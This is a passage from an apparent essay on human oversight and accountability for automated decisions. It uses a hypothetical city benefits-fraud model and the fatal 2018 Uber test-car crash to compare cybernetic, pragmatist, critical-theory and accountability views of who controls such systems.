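If each of the city's 500 flags counts as an instruction to refuse, the instruction is wrong for 380 claims, so e is 0.76. The caseworkers release 330 of those, so s is about 0.87. If they also release 12 of the 120 improper claims, f is 0.1, the left side is 0.66 and the right side is 0.024, and review cuts the errors from 380 to 62. The test is very easy to pass when most flags are wrong. A caseworker who decided by coin toss would release about half of each group, and the errors would still fall to about 250.

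Now suppose the same caseworkers review the 9,500 unflagged claims, which the software would pay. Only 80 of those outputs are wrong, so e is about 0.008. If the caseworkers caught 90% of the improper claims and wrongly refused 1% of the proper ones, they would stop 72 improper payments and refuse 94 good claims. Total errors would rise from 80 to 102, even though the caseworkers would decide about 99% of the claims correctly.

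The three shares can also affect one another. Chiodo and colleagues describe a security check at the Melbourne Cricket Ground in 2025, where scanners flagged visitors for a manual search. Two flagged men got in with guns because nobody ran a metal detector over them. After frequent false alarms, the staff may have stopped expecting to find anything. A high e makes review more worthwhile, but it can also raise f as reviewers start to let everyone through. Measuring s and f requires experiments with real reviewers.

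Some errors cost more than others. Let a be the cost of leaving a wrong output in place, b the cost of spoiling a right one and k the cost of reviewing one file. Review is then worthwhile only if

a·e·s > b·(1 − e)·f + k

Suppose refusing a proper claim costs £1,000, mostly in debt and rent arrears for the household, paying an improper claim costs £500, and reviewing a file costs £40. The table applies these costs to the three thresholds the city considered earlier, with the same s and f.

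| Arrangement | Proper claims refused | Improper claims paid | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay every claim | 0 | 200 | £100,000 |
| 500 flags, no review | 380 | 80 | £420,000 |
| 500 flags, with review | 50 | 92 | £116,000 |
| 250 flags, no review | 170 | 120 | £230,000 |
| 250 flags, with review | 22 | 128 | £96,000 |
| 1,000 flags, with review | 112 | 65 | £184,500 |

At the present threshold, review saves £304,000 a month. Raising the threshold without review saves £190,000, and doing both costs least. The first row shows that, at these prices, paying everyone would cost the city less than keeping its present system with its caseworkers. The table leaves out the fraud that checks deter and the harm of waiting for a held payment. The ranking also depends on the prices. If an improper payment cost £1,500, the present threshold with review would be cheapest, at £208,000.

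### How the person enters the computation

The condition for useful review covers a person who makes one decision at the end. Chiodo and colleagues classify a wider range of setups using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. They treat the person as an outside source that the program pauses to ask questions. A question is a "real query" only if the answer can change which outputs are still possible, and the power to stop the program doesn't count as one.

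A route planner can involve the driver in three ways. If it offers one route to accept or reject, the setup is trivial monitoring, which has no real queries. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, the setup is an endpoint action, with one real query at the end. If the driver answers a series of questions, each depending on earlier answers, the setup is an involved interaction, with several real queries and possibly no fixed limit on their number. The three setups correspond respectively to total functions, many-one reductions and Turing reductions.

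Chiodo and colleagues classify the setup in the fatal Uber crash as trivial monitoring. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds and warned the safety driver with 0.2 seconds left.

The city's caseworkers perform an endpoint action, because they choose between releasing and refusing a payment. If the overnight match puts every released payment back on hold, this is no longer a real query, since both answers lead to the same result. An involved interaction can make a large choice manageable. For example, twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million options, too many to read through in a list.

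Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because each question reveals something about what the software is doing. They also find a trade-off that they call unavoidable. As the person and the software pass the work back and forth, the process becomes easier to explain, but it becomes harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result. A single decision at the end makes responsibility easier to assign but leaves the software's part opaque.

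Calling the trade-off unavoidable may be too strong. If the city logged every answer, an analyst could rerun a case with one answer changed and see whether the result changed too. This test fails when either of two wrong answers would have been enough for a refusal, because correcting only one leaves the refusal in place. The trade-off also concerns who caused a result, but the city can decide in advance who must answer for that result.

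### Whose goals does the loop serve?

Someone has to choose the values in the table, and cybernetics doesn't tell them how. In u = K(r − y), the goal r comes from outside the formula. Ashby similarly argued in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* that nothing in a signal marks it as noise until a recipient says which information matters. A claimant's fourth phone call is noise to a manager who wants to close files, but data to an analyst looking for false matches.

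Chin and colleagues partly answer the objection by making goal-setting a part of control and asking who is in control of what. If a delivery driver steals the load, the driver is in control and the company isn't. By the same reasoning, the city can be in control of its spending while the cleaner has no control over whether she can pay her rent. Wang and colleagues describe a slow outer loop that revises an inner loop's limits when the inner loop keeps failing. But somebody must also decide what counts as failure for the outer loop, so the objection stands. Who gets to set the goals is a question for critical theory.

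Any group can still use cybernetics to check whether it has the means to reach its own goal. If the cleaner's goal is to pay her rent on Friday and an appeal takes three months, the delay is enough to make her control loop fail, however fair the hearing is. This approach treats contestation as a signal that matters only for what it changes, so it leaves out the argument for hearing people even when the decision about them was right.

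An experiment could test the theory. Researchers would randomly assign similar benefit offices to four groups, leaving targets and time per file unchanged. Caseworkers in the first group would see the payroll record, those in the second would get a button that permanently corrects a false match, those in the third would get both, and those in the fourth would get neither. The researchers would then count the households whose payments go on hold again within three months because of the same false match. If control depends on what caseworkers can see and do, these repeat holds should fall sharply only in the third group. The theory would be wrong about this work if either change alone reduced repeat holds as much as both together, or if caseworkers with both left false matches in place because their managers still counted refusals.

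## Pragmatist theory: control as inquiry by the people affected

In cybernetics, someone outside the control loop chooses its goal. The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought people should test their goals the same way they test their methods. He was a leading pragmatist, and pragmatists judge ideas by what happens when people act on them. In his theory, control comes from repeated trial and revision by a group that includes the people who live with the results.

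### Inquiry and publics

In *Logic: The Theory of Inquiry* (1938), Dewey describes inquiry as starting from a situation in which something is wrong but nobody knows what yet. People then define the problem, think of an answer, try it and check the consequences. How they define the problem affects which answers they try. A caseworker who reads the cleaner's complaint as "claimant denies income" will ask her for payslips she doesn't have, while one who reads it as "we may have matched the wrong person" will compare addresses.

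A complaint is therefore information about a problem, although someone still has to check it, because people with improper claims complain too. For a pragmatist, a complaint can also show that the goal itself is wrong. Each month the city's caseworkers release 330 wrongly flagged claims, and the city counts these as correct results. If 30 of those households write that the money arrived after the rent was due, the city learns that its error count leaves out late payments.

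Rydenfelt, in *Pragmatism, social inquiry and the method of democracy*, explains how Dewey applied this to government. Dewey held that a policy "is, logically, and should be actually, of the nature of an experiment". Its results show whether it met its goal and whether the goal was worth pursuing. Dewey accepted that judging the results requires further values, but replied that physicists also need standards for what counts as evidence, and revise them as they go. This fairly answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't help a city whose claimants and taxpayers judge the same results by different standards.

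In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey defined a public as the people whom other people's dealings affect indirectly, but seriously enough that the consequences need managing. When the city buys a model from a software firm, the claimants aren't parties to the contract, but some lose a month's rent because of it. The claimants are a public in Dewey's sense, and so are the taxpayers who fund improper payments. Dewey compared such people to someone wearing a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it.

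Rydenfelt doubts that this knowledge is enough to justify involving ordinary citizens, since experts could easily collect it. He argues instead that social experiments need citizens who are willing and organised enough to take part, because the experiments take place in people's everyday lives. Citizens help define the problem, live under the trial policy and help judge the results, though experts may run the process. This leaves it unclear how much control citizens have. A claimant whose payment is on hold is living under the policy, but she has no control unless her judgement of the results can change the next version.

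### Three models of the Uber crash

People can agree about what happened and still disagree about what the problem was. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit and killed Herzberg. The table follows the timeline in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

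| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", discarding her earlier positions at each change | Looking down |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
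| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and starts to slow gently | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Still moving at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. It relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies. Fortune (2019) reported that the system's design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking. Five months earlier, according to Streetsblog USA, it had cut its test crews from two people to one. It rarely checked the recordings from the driver-facing camera.

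Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, draw three structural causal models of the crash. Such a model is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects, with a function for each effect. In the first model the driver can take over, and a simple version of the function is

Trajectory = Brake or Software or Driver

Each term is true if that component acts to change the car's path. All three were false that night, and making any one of them true would have changed the path. Poechhacker and Kacianka also give a version in which the car brakes by itself only if the emergency brake and the software agree:

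Trajectory = (Brake and Software) or Driver

Now only the driver, and not the brake or the software, could have changed the path alone. If an investigator asks which single failure made the difference, the first formula gives three answers and the second gives only the driver.

In the second model, the driver affects the car only through the software, which can weaken or block her actions. In the third, no arrow runs from the driver to the car's path, so she can't be accountable for it. Poechhacker and Kacianka suggest that many people will find one of the models intuitive because the word "autonomous" implies that the car acts on its own, which leaves the company to answer for the crash. Manufacturers and insurers would probably prefer a model in which the driver also affects the car's path.

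Poechhacker and Kacianka treat all three models as valid simplifications and ask which best reflects the experience and norms of the people who will use the model. Treating all three as valid goes too far, because they also accept that data can refute a model, and the NTSB's findings refute the third. Vasquez could take control at any moment by steering, braking or accelerating. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been watching the road. The second model is wrong about the steering wheel, but it accurately describes how she got information, because the software determined whether and when she got a warning.

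The facts don't settle how far back the explanation should go. A structural causal model takes some variables as given and explains others. If it takes the driver's attention as given, the explanation stops at Vasquez and her phone, but a model that explains her attention has to include crew size and supervision, which Uber controlled. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, but called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

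The criminal case focused on the driver, Vasquez, whom prosecutors charged with negligent homicide in September 2020. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud and Snow, 2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Vasquez only partly fits Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone, because she had real control but wasn't using it.

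A pragmatist would also ask what each explanation helps people to fix. Convicting Vasquez did nothing about the one-second pause, which Uber had introduced to prevent hard braking from false alarms. Uber removed the pause after the crash and reported no increase in such braking. It also made the software keep an object's earlier positions, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away. In a simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. This was inquiry in Dewey's sense, but it came after the death of Herzberg, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

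### Bringing publics into the loop

Uber's engineers and managers made most of these changes, with no obvious role for the people who walk in Tempe. In *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) propose a way to include such people when a decision system raises a contentious public question. In their view, there are several publics with competing interests, which should deliberate by exchanging reasons instead of just voting, and may still disagree at the end. Shen and colleagues also follow Dewey in holding that publics form around an issue, so designers can help create a public by making a hidden conflict visible.

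Shen and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Officials may care most about its overall accuracy, while defendants may care more about how often it wrongly labels someone high-risk. Shen and colleagues would give both groups tools that explain the trade-off without technical language, and ask them to write a policy proposal together. Researchers could test participants before and after the discussion to see whether it changed their decisions.

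Shen and colleagues proposed this but did not build or test a system. Their proposal also covers only part of Dewey's method. In Rydenfelt's account, people deliberate to define problems and suggest answers, but they still have to try an answer and judge its effects. If the city's claimants and officials jointly proposed raising the threshold, they would still need to see next month's figures and have the power to change the threshold again.

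### Inquiry before release or regulation after harm

Pragmatists disagree about when this inquiry should happen. In *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) defend "sociotechnical pragmatism". They reject both blanket opposition to AI and the belief that better technology will solve social problems. They would decide empirically, case by case, whether a system is fit for a high-risk use. They would compare it with the existing way of making the decision, state the trade-offs openly, and provide for feedback and redress. Rydenfelt (2025) objects that this makes regulation a reaction to harm, and argues that inquiry should come before release.

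The charge is partly unfair, because Watson and colleagues support checks before a system goes on the market and internal audits that look for risks before anyone gets hurt. The more important difference is what people examine at that stage, since an auditor can confirm that the city's model meets a standard for accuracy without asking claimants whether accuracy is the right standard. Watson and colleagues ask how the people in the data could influence such choices, but they don't specify a procedure.

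Rydenfelt's position also has a difficulty, because he argues in his earlier work on Dewey that the final test of a policy is what happens when people live under it. He allows that simulations may one day replace some real trials, but doubts that they can test a policy's goals in addition to its methods. Uber's simulation could show that the new software would have braked in time, but not whether Tempe's residents wanted test cars on their streets, so inquiry has to continue after release.

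Early inquiry by the people affected can still prevent a lot of harm. Pedestrians had crossed that stretch of road before, as Streetsblog USA noted, so local people could have told Uber that its cars would encounter jaywalkers. Rydenfelt's case for acting early is strongest where the harm is permanent. A city can compensate someone for a late benefit payment, but an eviction is much harder to undo.

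### Trials that harm claimants

An experiment on benefit claimants can leave someone without food or rent. Dewey would reply that every policy is already an experiment. The city, for example, holds 380 proper payments a month without measuring what happens to those households. His reply is a good argument for measuring the effects of existing policy, but it doesn't justify exposing anyone to a new risk.

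Some trials reduce the risk. Suppose the city randomly chose half of the flagged claims and paid them while caseworkers checked. About 190 of these would be proper and 60 improper. Caseworkers would normally stop 54 of the 60, so at £500 each the city would pay out an extra £27,000 a month if it recovered nothing. The 190 households with proper claims would get their money on time. The change would be worth making if a late payment costs such a household more than about £142 on average. The city could estimate that cost by comparing rent arrears in the two halves. People whose claims caseworkers later refused, rightly or wrongly, might have to repay the money, so the city would need to recover it on lenient terms.

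A trial of the lower threshold would be much harder to defend, because it would put another 470 proper claims on hold. The city could first have caseworkers check the extra files without stopping any payments.

Trial and revision can also become an excuse for releasing poor systems. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, in *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, describe digital services in "permanent beta", which companies release half-finished and fix as they fail. These fixes may be superficial. Ruckenstein (2025), in *The Darker Qualities of Repair*, finds that corrective clicks, workflow fixes and cosmetic repairs can hide an organisation's problems and make them worse. When a caseworker releases the cleaner's payment every month, that corrective click helps the cleaner but also keeps the false match out of the refusal figures.

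### People who cannot organise

Dewey worried that modern publics were too scattered to recognise themselves as publics. Each of the city's wrongly flagged claimants, for example, sees only their own letter. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that members of the public have little time, money or technical training. Rydenfelt considers this a serious difficulty because he holds that social inquiry can't begin without willing and organised citizens.

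Organisations can do some of this inquiry for the people affected. Suppose 60 of the 380 claims wrongly flagged each month come from false payroll matches. Each of the five caseworkers sees about 12 of them a month, labelled "undeclared income" and mixed in with 88 other files. If one in ten of these claimants went to the same advice centre, its staff would see six people a month with the same problem and could spot the pattern by the summer. The city could help by printing the centre's number on every letter and publishing its count of disputed matches. It could also pay claimants to attend regular meetings, as pilots with claimants' councils try to do. None of this helps people who are afraid to complain, and an organised group may not represent them.

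### The matching rule as an experiment

Suppose the advice centre reports the pattern, and the analyst proposes that a payroll match should also require the same address. The city tries this for a month on a random half of the matches. The new rule removes 27 of the 30 false matches in that half, but misses three improper claims by people who have moved. Applying it to every match would spare 54 households a hold each month and let through six more improper claims. Claimants and officials can then decide together whether to keep the rule, and whether to start counting days of delay as well as wrong refusals.

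In this arrangement, control comes from using complaints to revise the rule. The cleaner's appeal starts the inquiry and can help people she has never met. The analyst and the head of benefits are responsible for acting on what they learn, and the caseworker for passing on what he sees. The arrangement depends on officials agreeing to share decisions they could make alone.

Pragmatists would be wrong about this kind of work if experts did just as well alone. An experiment could test this in 40 benefit offices with the same software, budgets and access to complaints. In 20 of them, chosen at random, a paid panel of claimants would help decide which problems to investigate, which changes to try and what counts as an improvement. In the other 20, analysts would make these decisions alone. After a year, auditors who don't know which offices have panels would count the households with valid claims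 that fell behind on rent because of a late or refused payment. Pragmatists predict that the number will fall further in the offices with panels. If it falls equally in both groups, the complaints were useful as information, but sharing the decisions with claimants added no control over this harm.

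## Critical theory: who sets the terms of the system

Officials who share control of the matching rule with claimants can take it back. Critical theorists ask how officials came to control the rule. Their tradition began in 1920s Germany with the Frankfurt School, a group of philosophers and social scientists who drew on Marx. They study how arrangements that favour some people come to look natural or technically necessary to everyone else. Critical theorists hold that technical design gives some people power over others, so a reviewer who applies a system's categories does not control the system.

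When a caseworker opens the cleaner's file and reads "undeclared income", he can decide whether she has any, and that decides the result in her case. Caseworkers use this control to get 330 households a month their money. But other people decided what he would be asked. He can't record that the city underpaid her last year, or that it shouldn't stop anyone's rent money over a shared birthday, because the screen has no field for either.

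### When administration replaces agreement

Jürgen Habermas, the best-known of the later Frankfurt School philosophers, explained in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) how administration can crowd out discussion. According to Jütten's *The Colonization Thesis* (2011), people live partly in a "lifeworld" of families, schools and neighbourhoods, where they coordinate by reaching an understanding with each other. They also deal with the economy and the state administration, two systems that coordinate people through money and power. These systems save a lot of effort, since a shopper and a shopkeeper can trade without agreeing on anything except the price. But they do damage when money and power take over activities that depend on mutual understanding, such as bringing up children. Habermas called this the colonisation of the lifeworld.

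Habermas's example is care for an elderly person. Family and neighbours may have worked out who helps and when, but to get help from the state, the person has to make an individual legal claim, and the office selects the parts of the situation that its rules can process. Habermas called this "violent abstraction", and thought it could change how the person sees himself and how willing the neighbours are to help. Suppose the cleaner sleeps at her father's flat three nights a week. The city's form has room for only one address, and the model treats a second address in another record as a sign of risk. The caseworker then asks her which address is correct, though neither alone describes how the family lives.

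Jütten accepts much of this diagnosis, but objects that Habermas explains the damage as a malfunction in how society reproduces itself, which doesn't show that anyone has been wronged. For Jütten, the wrong occurs when an institution disappoints people's legitimate expectations, meaning hopes they had good reason to hold. An official therefore can't diagnose the damage from the records alone, because someone has to ask the cleaner what she could reasonably expect from the city.

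Legal categories also protect people. The Dutch official who refused grants to students with cars dealt with applicants personally, and a fixed rule would have served them better. Habermas recognised that welfare law both guarantees freedom and takes it away. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he gave up the view that it must always do both, and called welfare measures paternalistic when their restrictive side effects are ignored. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it leaves the city with the practical question of which of its categories do harm.

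### The technical code

In *Democratic Rationalization*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg looks for social power in the design of machines. He uses "technical code" to mean the social choices that are built into a design's standards and later look like plain engineering. His main example is American steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. After several deadly accidents in 1816, the city of Philadelphia asked experts how to make the boilers safer. The Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations in 1837, but boilermakers and steamboat owners resisted them. Congress passed effective laws only in 1852, by which time about 5,000 people had died. Thicker boiler walls, safety valves and other measures then sharply reduced accidents.

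Engineers had known for years how to build a safer boiler. People disagreed about how much safety passengers were due, and politics settled the dispute. Afterwards, a proper boiler had to have the thicker wall, so nobody priced it as an optional extra. The city's hold on flagged payments could change in the same way. If the law banned stopping a payment before a person had checked the file, suppliers would build systems without automatic holds, and officials would stop counting the lost holds as a drawback.

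Feenberg also argues that a trade-off often belongs to a particular design, and that a better design can remove it. In 1844, British factory owners warned that limits on child labour would ruin them, but industry adapted. In the city, raising the threshold flags fewer proper claims but misses more improper ones. Matching payroll records by national insurance number instead of by name could reduce both errors, because it would separate the cleaner from the warehouse worker and catch improper claims by people whose employers had misspelt their names. Still, two historical successes don't show that better designs usually exist, and any search for something rare in imperfect records will leave some errors to trade against each other.

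"Democratic rationalisation" is Feenberg's term for technical change that people win by challenging the interests a design serves. The French telephone company built the Minitel, a home terminal, to give subscribers access to databases, and users turned it into a way to chat with strangers. AIDS patients, whom doctors had kept out of experimental treatment to protect them, organised and gained access to it. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?* objects that Feenberg has no clear standard for what makes such a change democratic, and says too little about equality and rights. This objection matters in the city because a taxpayers' association that forced officials to lower the threshold would also be changing a technical system from outside, and 850 households with good claims would have their payments held.

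### Explanations and the people who use them

To challenge a design, people need to know how it works. Berry (2023), in *Explanatory Publics*, argues for a social right to explanation, which goes beyond an individual's legal right to learn about a particular decision. Citizens could demand accounts of the systems that govern them, and would have the education to question those accounts. Berry warns that legal duties push designers towards explanations that are just good enough to provide legal cover.

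He distinguishes an explanatory product from an explanatory process. A letter telling the cleaner that her main risk factor was "undeclared income" is a product. A process would let her and others follow the decision step by step: a payroll file arrived on the 3rd, the software matched it to her by name and birthday, her score crossed the threshold, the hold began, and a caseworker refused the claim on the 12th. She could then identify the match as the mistake. People at a public meeting could also ask why the city matches by name at all.

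Berry doesn't say who would run or pay for the education this requires. That education may also be less necessary than he suggests. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) cites Walmsley's argument that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how a system made it. The cleaner doesn't need to understand risk scoring to know that she never worked in a warehouse. Understanding matters more when people want to change the rule, and Berry's worry about capacity is justified there. Murray-Rust and colleagues observe that freedom of information requests are useful to committed citizens' groups but opaque to many individuals.

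### Designing for lasting disagreement

Habermas hoped that people could settle disputes by the better argument. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that every consensus excludes somebody and that conflict is a permanent part of democracy. In her theory, agonistic pluralism, institutions should turn enemies into adversaries. Adversaries share democratic principles but disagree about what these require, and they accept each other's right to fight for their side.

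The disagreement over the threshold is of this kind, because the best setting depends on how bad people think an improper payment is. A taxpayers' group and a claimants' union could agree on every fact and still disagree about that. Mouffe would not expect any meeting to settle the question permanently. The city would have to choose a threshold and let the losing side reopen the question.

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, turn her theory into a guide for designers. They call a system contestable if it is open and responsive to disputes throughout its life, and ask designers to picture it as an "Agonistic Arena". An earlier paper from the same project, *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), divides contestation into five loops:

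| Loop | In the city |
|---|---|
| Individual appeal | The cleaner disputes her refusal |
| Taking part in development | Claimants challenge the matching rule while analysts build and test it |
| Taking part in policy-making | Residents argue before the council about whether a flag should stop a payment |
| Two second-order loops | Staff search the disputes for faults in the system as a whole, so that 40 appeals about payroll matches lead to a review of the rule |

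*Contestable Camera Cars* says that most research covers individual appeals or the early stages of development, and calls for more work on the second-order loops. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that an agonistic design should be easy to reverse. For the city, this would mean a contract it can end early and enough trained staff to work without the model.

Alfrink and colleagues tested their guide in five workshops, where 18 practitioners redesigned an existing public system and produced ten concepts. The workshops showed that designers can work with the idea, but not whether claimants would win more disputes, because nobody built the designs. *People's Compute* (2025) also argues that making single applications contestable is not enough, and calls for attention to the infrastructure behind them, to groups instead of individuals, and to who holds power. If one company supplies the model to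 50 cities, a council that persuades its own data team may still be unable to change the software.

### The person the decision is about

Two papers from 2026 apply this criticism to human oversight. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that research on oversight focuses on the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses a system, and on whether that person relies on it too much. Ji thinks researchers should also ask whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. The four conditions for effective oversight described earlier are open to this criticism because they all concern the overseer. The city could meet all four without the cleaner knowing that a model existed.

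Ji also criticises research on recourse, which studies what people could change about themselves to get a better result. Such research usually takes the target as given. It might show how a claimant could avoid a flag without examining whether the flag should exist. Ji's main subject, though, is "opting", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's word for big, irreversible choices about one's life. Ji argues that AI can make people feel they are choosing a future when the system has already narrowed it. Someone claiming a benefit to pay the rent is rarely choosing a future in this sense, but one of Ji's remedies still applies. Suppose the cleaner gives up a place on a nursing course because her payment stops. If she wins her appeal, the city owes her the money, but under what Ji calls "counterfactual reparation" it should also help her get back onto the course.

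Wilson and colleagues criticise the reassurance that oversight offers the public. "Humanwashing" uses a person's presence to make a decision system look safer than it is, much as greenwashing makes a product look better for the environment than it is. The phrase "human in the loop" makes this easier because it has two meanings. In everyday use, keeping someone in the loop means sending them information, usually without expecting them to act. In a control loop, information leads to action. A manager who receives a monthly email about the model is in the loop only in the first sense, but readers of a press release may assume the second.

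They test a claim of human control by asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. Suppose the city announces that a trained caseworker makes every refusal. The announcement passes the test for refusals, since caseworkers release most of the flagged claims. But it can still mislead, even though it is true, because it leaves out the hold, which the software imposes on its own.

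### What critics of the theory reply

A caseworker can fairly complain that critical theory doesn't tell her what to do. Wilson and colleagues end by proposing surveys and observation of people at work, and Alfrink and colleagues acknowledge that debate about contestability has favoured principles over practices. The theory can do harm if she concludes from it that her decisions don't matter, because a family's rent may depend on them. Critical theorists can answer that they are addressing the people who buy and design the system. That is true, but it means the caseworker needs another theory for her daily work. She could at least have a button marked "the category does not fit", with a monthly count of its use sent to the council.

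Refusing automation can also leave biased human decisions in place, and those can be worse. Suppose the city scraps the model and lets caseworkers choose 500 files by instinct. If 5% of those claims are improper, the caseworkers find at most 25 improper claims and put 475 good ones on hold. The model does better on both counts, flagging 120 improper claims and 380 good ones. An analyst can also check whether the model flags one nationality more than another, but can't check this for caseworkers unless someone logs every choice they make. This is a strong argument against simply going back to the old way, but it has less force against Feenberg, who rejects the philosopher Martin Heidegger's sweeping condemnation of modern technology and wants different designs.

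The objection that open conflict favours the well organised is the hardest to answer, and Feenberg's own cases support it. AIDS patients succeeded because gay rights groups had built networks before the disease appeared. Steamboat owners held off effective regulation for decades while unorganised passengers kept dying. The city's wrongly flagged claimants are as scattered as the publics Dewey worried about, so if officials open the threshold to challenge, the taxpayers' association's lawyer may write in before any claimant does.

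Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, treat collective contestation as a guardrail against arbitrary and exclusionary decisions, and want to strengthen people's ability to use it. For the city, that could mean paying for a claimants' union and a lawyer. Without such support, agonism could give the strongest group another way to win. But closed decisions also favour organised interests, since a software company's sales team can always get a meeting.

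### Whether to build it

Murray-Rust and colleagues include whether to build a system among the decisions the public should share. The city's officials began by asking how to find improper claims. At the prices used earlier, paying every claim would cost less than running the present system. Even by the officials' own standards, then, the case for building it is weak unless its checks deter enough fraud.

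Claimants might have started by looking for households that receive too little. Suppose the analyst used the same kind of model for this and it was just as accurate, with 120 of 500 flags right and 380 wrong. The 380 households flagged by mistake would get a phone call they didn't need, and nobody would lose a month's rent. The choice of what to search for determines who bears the consequences of the model's mistakes, and a caseworker reviewing a file can't make that choice.

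The best time to refuse a system is before the city depends on it. *Artificial Intentions* (2026) applies the political theorist Langdon Winner's work to AI in government and argues that AI creates demand for particular data, expertise and infrastructure. After five years with the system, the city would have a payroll-data contract, a team of analysts and few staff who remembered how to work without it. Cancelling would then look impractical, even if the original decision had been close.

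Critical theorists would say that control lies with whoever can set the system's goal, reject its categories or refuse the system. On this view, the council and the supplier should answer for the harm that the categories cause, and the caseworker should answer for how he uses the choices he has. An appeal is a weak way to contest the system unless it can challenge the goal, the categories or the decision to use the system.

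Critical theory therefore makes a prediction that pragmatism does not. Suppose 60 cities considering the same system are randomly split into three groups of 20. In the first group, claimants elect representatives whose vote binds the city on what the system looks for, whether a flag stops a payment, and whether to buy the system at all. In the second, elected representatives get the same pay, papers and meetings, but officials can overrule them. In the third, officials decide alone and spend the same money on extra caseworkers. After two years, auditors count the improper payments and the households with valid claims that went more than a week without money. If claimants need power over the terms, the binding vote should reduce the number of such households far more than the advisory panels do, and the panels should do little better than officials alone. If advice works as well as a binding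 vote, the officials lacked knowledge and the claimants did not need power. The auditors should also count households that belong to no claimants' group separately, because a gain confined to members would support the objection that open conflict favours the well organised.

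## Algorithmic accountability: who must answer to whom

Claimants who win a binding vote on the system's terms still have to find out whether officials follow them, and need a way to act if they don't. Researchers on algorithmic accountability study who must explain a system's results, who may question them, and what can happen afterwards. Many start from a definition of accountability that the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens wrote with the European Union's institutions in mind.

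### Actor and forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body, such as a court. The consequences can be informal, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen can't punish anyone, but they can expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister. If no consequences are possible, the actor is only passing on information.

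Publishing the city's threshold on a website doesn't make anyone accountable, because no particular body has to examine it. Consulting claimants beforehand doesn't either, since nobody has to justify the results to them afterwards.

Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. They apply different standards, so an office can satisfy one forum and fail another. A court would ask whether the cleaner's refusal was lawful, an auditor whether the model is worth its cost, and a claimants' union why the city never looks for underpayments.

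Maranke Wieringa applied this relationship to software in a 2020 literature review. *Computer Says No* (2021) quotes her description of algorithmic accountability as "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system", covering every stage of the system's life. Cobbe and colleagues report that she divides this life into the periods before, during and after, and identifies three kinds of actor. Decision-makers choose the system and specify what it should do, developers build it, and users make decisions with it. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren* (2022) draws on her review to say that actors must answer to people inside their organisation as well as to outsiders.

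The table applies this to the city, with a few details added to the example.

| Control point | Actor | Forum | Record | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and rule | Councillors who approved the system | Voters | Minutes of the vote | Losing their seats |
| Data | Analyst | Data protection regulator | List of sources and known faults | An order to stop using a source |
| Building or buying | Supplier | City's purchasing office | Contract and acceptance tests | Withheld payment |
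| Testing | Data team | Head of benefits | Error counts from the trial | No launch |
| Threshold | Head of benefits | None | His own notes | None |
| Individual review | Caseworker | Manager | Number of refusals | A poor performance review |
| Notice | Staff who write the letters | Ombudsman, if someone complains | Copy of the letter | Published criticism |
| Appeal | Benefits office | Tribunal | Case file | A reversed refusal |
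| Monitoring and shutdown | Compliance officer | Council's audit committee | Monthly totals | An order to suspend the system |

Nobody questions the head of benefits about the threshold, although lowering it could put valid claims from 470 more households on hold. The 330 households whose money arrives late each month can't appeal the hold, because the tribunal only hears appeals against refusals. The audit committee could ask about the 80 improper claims the city pays, but they appear in no record. Caseworkers do answer to their manager, who only asks why they refused so few claims.

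### Four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, still find throughout the research. The cleaner could meet all four in one afternoon of phone calls:

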